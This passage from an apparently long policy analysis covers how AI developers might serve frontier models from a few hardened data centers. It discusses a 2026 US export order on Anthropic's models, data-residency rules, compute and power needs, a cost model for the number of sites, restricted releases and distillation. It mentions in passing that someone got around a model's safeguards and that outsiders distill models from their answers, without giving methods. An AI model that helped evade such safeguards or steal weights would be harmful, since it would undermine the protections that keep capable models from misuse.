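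The new rule requires a license to export advanced chips to any foreign data center that gives companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country remote access to more than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100 chips. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips already abroad if the data center later starts such a service.

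A developer that wants to serve a model from abroad will mostly be affected by the new license requirements for particular countries. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Sending them to the UAE requires one unless every party has prior approval. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

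### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two models directly. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license for any export of either model. The order covered all destinations and all foreign nationals, wherever they were, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report on the letter carried by Dawn.

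American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The letter applied this rule to using a model, so a French student in Ohio needed a license to use Fable, as did Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

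The order restricted users wherever the models were served, so moving every replica to Virginia would not have restored anyone's access. Sites in Europe would not have helped European users either, because the letter also covered re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. Shipping the weights to a foreign site would presumably have needed a license too. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

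The government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Lutnick wrote that officials feared use by foreign military intelligence. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners for Mythos 5. Four days later the department revoked the order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

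The order's legal basis remains disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS didn't already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order overturned. Until a court or Congress settles the dispute, the government could send another developer a similar letter.

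The order weakens one argument for putting sites in foreign customers' countries. A site in Italy run by an American company doesn't protect Italy from an American cutoff unless Italy is prepared to take over the site. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models created uncertainty among allies and hurt their cyber capabilities. Allies that conclude they can't rely on American access will want their own weights, which an American developer's sites don't give them, wherever they are.

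### Hardened sites in allied countries

A company could keep most European customers by adding hardened sites in a close ally. The diffusion rule's conditions are a starting point, since BIS wrote them for weights that leave the country. To protect against top state attackers, the company would also need the measures in the *SL5 Standard*, some of which are harder to carry out abroad. For example, an American company can't vet a German technician as thoroughly as an American one without help from the German authorities. The host government would also have to promise in writing to give notice before using its legal powers on the site, and not to interfere with the weights. The company should keep the key broker in its home country in case the government breaks its promise.

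Customers who forbid processing outside Europe need two European sites, because with only one they would have no service whenever it failed. Each site must be able to carry the whole European load, which means 100% spare capacity. The developer would also have two more copies of the weights to protect. In the illustrative fleet, adding two European sites to the three at home raises the yearly chance of theft from 15% to 19% if the new sites are as secure as the home sites, and to 31% if each has a 10% yearly risk.

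The pair would serve everyone who asks for processing in the EU, but not those who ask for it in Germany, unless both sites were there. India wasn't among the 18 allies, so a developer that used that list would still lose customers who require processing in India. The approach works best where one jurisdiction has many customers and a government the developer trusts, mainly the EU and Japan.

### Local storage with central inference

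A developer can also leave customers' data where it is and send the model only what it needs to answer each question. An Italian insurer, for example, would keep its claims files, conversation history and logs on servers in Milan. When an employee asks about a claim, software there picks out the relevant pages and sends them with the question to a hardened site in the United States. The site answers and deletes what it received, so it holds only a few pages of the archive for a few seconds.

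The software in Milan can also replace names and policy numbers with labels such as "Customer 17" before it sends the pages. The table that links labels to people stays in Milan, and the software restores the names when the answer arrives. The details of an unusual accident can still identify someone without a name.

This arrangement complies with rules that restrict only where data is stored. In 2018 the Reserve Bank of India ordered payment companies to store their data only in India, and later clarified that they could process payments abroad if they deleted the foreign copy within a day. The arrangement doesn't satisfy a contract that requires processing in the EU, however briefly the pages stay in America. Under the GDPR, sending them there still counts as a transfer, so the insurer needs one of the legal grounds described above.

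Safety monitoring can require a developer to keep records it would otherwise delete. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and acknowledged that this had real drawbacks with customers. The records could stay in Milan, but Anthropic's American staff would then need access to them, and European regulators also treat remote access from abroad as a transfer. If the developer instead deletes such customers' records immediately, it loses evidence of the attacks its monitoring is meant to catch.

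## Computing capacity, cost and partial versions

A developer that closes 17 of its 20 sites still gets the same requests, so the remaining three need nearly all the chips and electricity of the old fleet, plus a reserve in case one fails. Analysts measure AI data centers by their power in megawatts or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 megawatts), so the first thing to check is whether sites with that much power exist.

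### How much power the answers need

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total capacity over time. It had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025 it used roughly half of its computing for inference and half for research and training, so its products ran on about 0.95 GW.

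Anthropic's total is less certain, because the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. The evidence on how Anthropic divides its computing is better, because in October 2026 the company published its S-1, the prospectus that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and at most another 7% to free use of its Claude models.

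Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 1.6 million NVIDIA H100 chips, with a plausible range of 1 million to 2.5 million. That is about 1.6 GW at roughly 1,000 H100 equivalents per megawatt, the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for Google's own chips. The share used to answer users' requests isn't public, so the table's figure of half is a guess.

The last column shows how large each of three equal sites would have to be if any two had to carry the whole load.

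| Developer and date | All computing | Share for serving | Power for serving | Each of three sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | about 50% | 0.95 GW | 0.48 GW |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.4 GW | at most 34% | 0.48 GW | 0.24 GW |
| Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | about 1.6 GW | 50% (guess) | 0.8 GW | 0.4 GW |
| OpenAI, end of 2026 | 5–6 GW (forecast) | 50% (assumed) | 2.5–3 GW | 1.3–1.5 GW |
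| Anthropic, end of 2026 | 5–6 GW (forecast) | at most 34% | 1.7–2 GW | 0.9–1 GW |

The forecasts for 2026 come from third parties cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's share is its share of spending, which only roughly matches its share of power. OpenAI's figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's own customers. Including them could raise those figures by up to a quarter.

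### Sites of that size

In September 2026, the largest AI data center in the world was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 946 megawatts (MW) for computing. By November, an Amazon campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824 MW. These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

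At the end of 2025, three sites, each half the size of New Carlisle, could have carried any one of these developers' services. A year later, OpenAI would need three sites, each larger than any in existence. Anthropic would need three sites the size of New Carlisle, and it has one, which it may also want for training. Most of the other sites at the top of the list belong to competitors, and none was built to the *SL5 Standard*.

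Epoch AI lists five larger sites that should reach between 1,531 and 2,263 MW in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW and half of it serves users, three sites would need 3 GW each to carry the load with one site down, which is more than the largest listed site should reach. Five sites would need 1.5 GW each, which all five listed sites should reach.

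The largest sites and demand for computing power are growing at similar rates. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year over 2024 and 2025. To serve everything from three sites, a developer would therefore have to keep building near the record size.

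Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports a lease on a planned campus that, by the estimate above, would have more than enough capacity for OpenAI's whole serving load for 2027. OpenAI would still need an equally large site elsewhere as a backup.

More efficient models reduce the power needed for each task. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of both a lower price and better efficiency. But it also says demand has consistently exceeded supply, so it is likely to use any savings to serve more requests.

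### Electricity and local consent

Epoch AI's figures leave out cooling, which it usually assumes adds 20% to 40% to peak power demand. A site with 1.5 GW of computing would therefore draw 1.8 to 2.1 GW at peak, more than twice San Diego's average consumption.

Three sites of this size depend on three large grid connections, so losing one permit removes a third of the fleet, while twenty smaller sites can each use whatever spare power the local grid has. According to Brookings, legislators from both parties in some American states are advancing bills to halt data center construction statewide, and some governors want new taxes on the electricity that data centers use. On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's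 IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*).

After the November 2026 midterm elections, in which data centers were a major issue, OpenAI tried to win over local communities. It promised to stop using confidentiality agreements with public officials and to show residents its construction plans, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. Such openness may help a company get permits, but detailed plans of a hardened site would also help spies. A company could publish its noise, water and power figures and withhold the layout, if the community accepts that.

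If the spare chips in the reserve do work that can wait, a site could drop that work whenever the local grid is short of power. Anthropic has pledged to cut its power use at times of peak demand.

Waiting for power is expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, built a financial model of data centers and found that how long a site takes to start running matters more than energy prices or taxes. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime.

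### Chips and contracts that do not move

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI rented 457 MW of AMD chips for six years from a smaller provider.

Anthropic's prospectus lists contracts that would complicate serving its strongest model from only a few data centers. The company has agreed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. If it moved that model out of their data centers, it would need another use for the capacity. It could serve weaker models there or train new ones, although training a frontier model would also put its weights in those data centers.

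Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI has the opposite problem. Anthropic is renting chips worth up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A developer would have little reason to spend heavily on shielding and guardrooms in a hall it could lose in three months.

Anthropic treats its computing as a single pool for training, research and customers. It spent years building software that spreads this work over chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Hardened sites would split the pool. Researchers could not easily use a hardened site at night because its software would be fixed, and a research cluster could not serve customers during a surge in demand unless it also held the weights. When demand exceeds its own capacity, Anthropic buys short-term capacity at a higher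 price. A hardened service could not use that capacity, so it would have to own enough for its busiest hour.

Each kind of chip has its own security architecture, as elsiejang1 points out, so engineers would have to verify the model's software separately for each kind the developer used. If one hardened site ran on Google's chips and another on NVIDIA's, a failure at either site would switch its customers to a different version of the software. Using one kind of chip at every site avoids this, but the developer then can't run the protected model under most of its existing contracts.

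Cloud providers also resell the models. Epoch AI infers that their services brought in about a fifth to a quarter of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025, while using roughly 10% of its computing. The providers could keep selling a hardened model by forwarding requests to the developer's sites, much as AWS already forwards requests between Regions. But they would earn less from hosting and might promote other models instead.

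Anthropic's own data centers offer a better opportunity to build in security. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing. It began signing these agreements around the end of September 2026. A tenant who signs before construction starts can ask for thick walls and interlocking doors, and IAPS argues that security costs less when builders include it from the start. But the partners will also manage the data centers day to day, so Anthropic would need a say in whom they hire.

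### Pooling demand across time zones

Offices in Tokyo, Milan and Chicago are busy at different hours, so a single fleet serving all three can use the same chips around the clock, while separate regional fleets would each need enough chips for their own peak. In this illustration, demand in each region is highest during the working day, half as high in the evening and a fifth as high at night.

| Eight-hour period | Americas | Europe | Asia | Total |
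|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working day in Asia | 25 | 6 | 20 | 51 |
| Working day in Europe | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Working day in the Americas | 50 | 15 | 4 | 69 |
| Capacity for each region's own peak | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

Separate regional fleets need 100 units of capacity and a shared fleet needs 69, which is 31% less. With a 50% reserve to cover the loss of one of three sites, the shared fleet needs about 104 units. Pooling therefore saves almost as much capacity as the reserve adds, if the regional fleets have no reserve.

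Measurements support a saving of about this size. Xia and colleagues, who built SkyLB, found that planning capacity for worldwide demand cut total serving costs by 25%. Their experiments used a small model and at most a dozen replicas, so a frontier service could save more or less. Martin and Dogar's timings also suggest that the daily cycle is real, since Claude 3 Haiku was slowest in London during the local working day.

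A developer can get this saving without closing any sites. AWS's global routing option already pools demand for the models that offer it, and its lower price encourages customers to choose it. Concentration would add savings only from customers who now insist on regional processing, and many of them would leave rather than give it up. Pooling also saves less if most customers live in one part of the world, and automated agents that work all night reduce the saving by flattening the daily cycle of demand.

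### A cost model for the number of sites

More sites mean more hardening, and fewer sites mean a larger reserve, so some number in between costs least. Let F be the yearly cost of hardening one site, beyond what an ordinary site would cost. Let K be the yearly cost of computing capacity that just meets peak demand. With S equal sites, the reserve that covers the loss of one costs K/(S − 1), by the earlier formula. The total extra cost is

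C = S × F + K/(S − 1)

An additional site is worth building as long as it shrinks the reserve by more than it costs to harden. Setting the derivative of C to zero, F − K/(S − 1)² = 0, gives the cheapest number of sites:

S = 1 + √(K/F)

The values in the table are illustrative, with K at $20 billion a year. Costs are in billions of dollars a year.

| Sites | Cost of the reserve | Total if F = 0.2 | Total if F = 1 | Total if F = 5 |
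|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20.4 | 22 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 10.6 | 13 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| 11 | 2 | 4.2 | 13 | 57 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 21 | 101 |

Cheaper hardening favors building more sites. If hardening costs $5 billion a site, three sites are cheapest. If it costs $0.2 billion a site, 11 are cheapest, and a company that built only three would pay an extra $6.4 billion a year.

The value of K is realistic for a large developer. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. That is about $13 billion per GW per year, so $20 billion a year would pay for roughly 1.5 GW.

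F is much harder to estimate. Nevo's "tens of billions" for full-scale SL5 facilities is the most relevant published figure, but it seems to cover whole facilities, not only their extra security. Brookings describes reinforced buildings, underground sites and air defenses as "available but costly" without giving prices.

Extra security could cost as little as $0.2 billion a year per site if, for example, a site needs 500 additional guards, escorts and custodians at $200,000 a year each, and $1 billion of additional construction spread over ten years. For the cost to reach $5 billion a year, the developer would have to spend something like $20 billion per site over four years on security alone, which would take very expensive special chips or a partly buried site.

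Delay could raise the low value considerably. If hardening held up a 1 GW site for a year, the Carnegie Endowment's estimate would imply a loss of more than $5 billion over the site's life, or about $0.5 billion a year over ten years. This figure is rough because Epoch AI found that data center costs don't scale quite linearly between 100 MW and 1 GW. Adding the annual loss to the $0.2 billion gives $0.7 billion per site and reduces the cheapest number of sites from 11 to six.

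Some costs of hardening don't depend on the number of sites, so they don't affect which number is cheapest. Verifying the model's software costs the same for three sites as for 20 if they use the same chips. Confidential computing uses up a share of total capacity, however many sites there are. NVIDIA reports minimal overhead in its own tests, but even a 2% loss of performance would cost $0.4 billion a year on a K of $20 billion.

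The reserve may cost less or more than the formula assumes. If the spare chips do overnight work that earns back three quarters of their cost, the cheapest number of sites falls to two with F at $5 billion and to six with F at $0.2 billion. But if customers are waiting for capacity, an idle chip also costs the company sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent serving customers. If idle chips lost the company revenue at that rate, K would be almost seven times as large, and with F at $5 billion the cheapest number of sites would be six instead of three. The actual loss is probably well below that rate, because the next customer is likely to pay less than the average one and researchers could also use the chips.

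These figures leave out the cost of theft, which is the reason for the plan. If each site has a yearly chance p of theft, and a theft causes a loss L, another site adds roughly p × L to the expected yearly loss, which works like an addition to F. Suppose p is 0.5% for a well-hardened site and F is $0.7 billion, including the delay. If the company would lose $100 billion from a theft, each site effectively costs another $0.5 billion a year, and the best number of sites is five. If the country as a whole would lose $1 trillion, each site effectively costs another $5 billion a year, and the best number is three. A company and a government could therefore want different numbers of sites even if they agreed on every technical fact.

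### Security and the race with competitors

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues that security's direct costs matter less to AI companies than the way it slows them down. When he wrote, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He considers a security measure untenable if it slows research or products by half, or annoys researchers so much that they leave for a rival. He adds that some traditional methods can't work at all. For example, companies can't require a security clearance from everyone, because many key employees aren't American citizens.

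He also explains why companies underestimate the benefit. A theft may never become public, and then the country is worse off but the company loses neither money nor reputation. This accounts for the difference between the $100 billion and $1 trillion losses in the model above.

Brundage nevertheless thinks that the most capable weights are worth protecting. Almost nobody needs direct access to them, and even most of the developer's own researchers can work through an interface. Like RAND, he compares weights to the private keys that secure internet traffic. He would apply strict security to a few systems and keep the rest convenient, and he says he doesn't want to go through extra steps to use ChatGPT himself. He also wants governments and companies to help pay for better confidential computing and openly published designs of secure interfaces.

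His objection applies less to serving sites than to research, because researchers testing ideas need to change code and talk to one another, while customers need only answers from a finished model. The main competitive disadvantage of a hardened service is a slower release. If a developer is three months ahead of its rivals and takes one month to load and verify a new model at the hardened sites, it loses a third of its lead on every new model unless it does this work before the model is finished. A developer whose models are very similar versions of one design could reuse most of the verified software, so the delay should shrink after the first release.

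Nevo argues that having the option does not slow AI development. This is true of research on chips and software but only partly true of buildings, because somebody has to pay for a standby site and hold its chips back from other uses. If the government pays, as Nevo proposes, the companies avoid most of that cost.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by contrast, calls for standards that are "productivity-optimised" and easy to update. The draft contains some good examples, such as letting staff work from San Francisco while the weights are stored elsewhere. But nobody has yet measured how much the standard would slow a company down, and a rule that looks harmless on paper can frustrate staff during an outage. A pilot would give better evidence than either side has now.

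A rule that applies to every leading developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage at home, but not the disadvantage against foreign companies. However, a foreign rival that can steal the weights gains more from weak security than from a one-month delay in its competitor's release.

### Hardening only the strongest model

The full plan would move everything to a few sites. A partial version would move only what most needs protection, and the simplest one would move the strongest model and leave weaker ones in ordinary data centers.

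This saves a lot of capacity. If the strongest model takes a fifth of the computing for customers, K falls from $20 billion to $4 billion a year. With F at $5 billion, the cheapest number of sites falls from three to two, and the extra cost from $25 billion to $14 billion. With F at $0.2 billion, the extra cost is about $2 billion with five or six sites, half the earlier minimum. Under the forecast for the end of 2026, OpenAI would need three sites of about 0.3 GW each for such a model, instead of 1.3 to 1.5 GW each. Sites of 0.3 GW already exist.

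High prices already push customers toward weaker models. Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models when it came out in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage of computing capacity soon, especially for agents that work with long texts. In that case, high-paying customers would keep the strongest models and everyday users would move to smaller ones. A developer that serves its strongest model from only a few data centers would reinforce a split that prices are already creating.

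If the weaker models also serve as the fallback during an outage, the developer needs no spare chips and could even run from a single site. The software for this exists, since Fable 5 automatically passes certain high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Customers whose agents depend on the stronger model would notice the difference, so some would still pay for a second site.

The rule has to cover every copy of the strongest model. If a developer served the model to banks from hardened sites and to everyone else from ordinary ones, the weights would be as exposed as before.

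### Serving only vetted customers

Limiting who may use a model can shrink demand much further. Suppose 100,000 vetted specialists each use a million tokens a working day, which is heavy use. They would need about 1.2 million tokens a second on average and perhaps 3.5 million at the busiest time. One group of chips produced 50,000 tokens a second in the earlier illustration, so about 70 groups, drawing about 9 MW, would be enough. Even if this estimate were ten times too low, the service would fit in one modest data center.

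Security would then make up most of the cost. Hardening two such sites at $0.2 billion each would cost $4,000 a year per user, which a defense ministry or a large bank could afford. At $5 billion each, it would cost $100,000. The lower figure is more plausible, because a 9 MW site should cost much less to harden than a gigawatt site. RAND's secure inference data centers, with their limited connections and fixed software, suit this kind of demand.

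Developers have tested the commercial half of this idea by limiting who can use some models and capabilities. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a handful of organizations because it considered existing safeguards insufficient. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 for general use and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers, governments and companies. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers while selling the model widely.

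These releases show that a developer can run a valuable model for a small group for a while, and that pressure to sell it more widely builds within months. They provide less evidence about the size of demand, because neither company has published how much its vetted users consume. They also don't show that anyone used hardened sites, since a model with few users could just as well run in a building shared with other services.

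They would not have protected the weights for long anyway, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and a thief could get the restricted abilities by stealing either. The same would be true of Astra if its restricted and public versions share their weights. A restricted release would limit theft only if the developer kept the underlying model out of ordinary sites entirely, as Anthropic could have done while Mythos Preview was its only model of that class.

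A developer could therefore serve each new model only from hardened sites while it is well ahead of any downloadable model, and release it to ordinary sites once downloadable models catch up. Customers would get the best models later or through a more limited service, but the hardened sites would never have to serve all of the world's demand.

### Serving only slow work

Some customers do not need immediate responses. A pharmaceutical company that wants a model to read 50,000 research papers overnight does not care whether each summary starts in one second or in an hour. Jobs like this suit a hardened site because screening the inputs, checking the outputs and sending them through a data diode can all take time.

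Slow jobs also need much less reserve capacity. If a site that promises results within 24 hours goes down for ten hours and then works through its queue in order, jobs are delayed by at most about ten hours, even if the site normally runs at 90% of its capacity. A single site would be enough to handle short failures, and the reserve would matter only for disasters. Slow jobs can also run when or where electricity is cheapest, and use capacity that is idle while other customers sleep.

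It is unclear how much of the demand could move, since none of the developers has published how much of their work is urgent and how much can wait. Agents are difficult to move because any delay at the site's boundary repeats at every step. To handle their jobs as work that can wait, the site would have to run the tools itself, in a separate zone, and return only the finished result. That works for analyzing documents or testing code, but not for booking a flight, which requires access to outside systems.

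### What the widely served models would give away

Even if the strongest model is well protected, thieves can still steal weaker ones, which may also be quite capable. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation, and the small model gains some of the larger one's abilities. The developer should therefore test the distilled model for dangerous abilities and secure it according to the results, however small the file is.

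Outsiders can also distill a model by training their own on its answers to their questions. Walls and diodes don't prevent this, because it requires no break-in. The illustrative site writes 10 million tokens a second, or 10 billion in 17 minutes, so someone who collected 10 billion over several weeks would not stand out in the traffic. Anthropic routes requests aimed at distillation from Fable 5 to a weaker model, as it does certain questions about hacking and biology.

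Brundage thinks people overstate the danger of training a model on another model's answers. Even if DeepSeek's R1 learned partly from OpenAI's o1, which he had not seen anyone prove, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. Copying answers also doesn't give the copier the large underlying model, which can matter for later training. Limiting the strongest model to vetted customers would help, since strangers could not collect its answers.

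The weaker models will also keep improving. In its article on the coming shortage, Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's frontier quickly. Within a year or two, every data center a company rents may be running a model as capable as the one it now keeps in its hardened data centers. The developer would have to decide again, with each new generation, which models to keep there.
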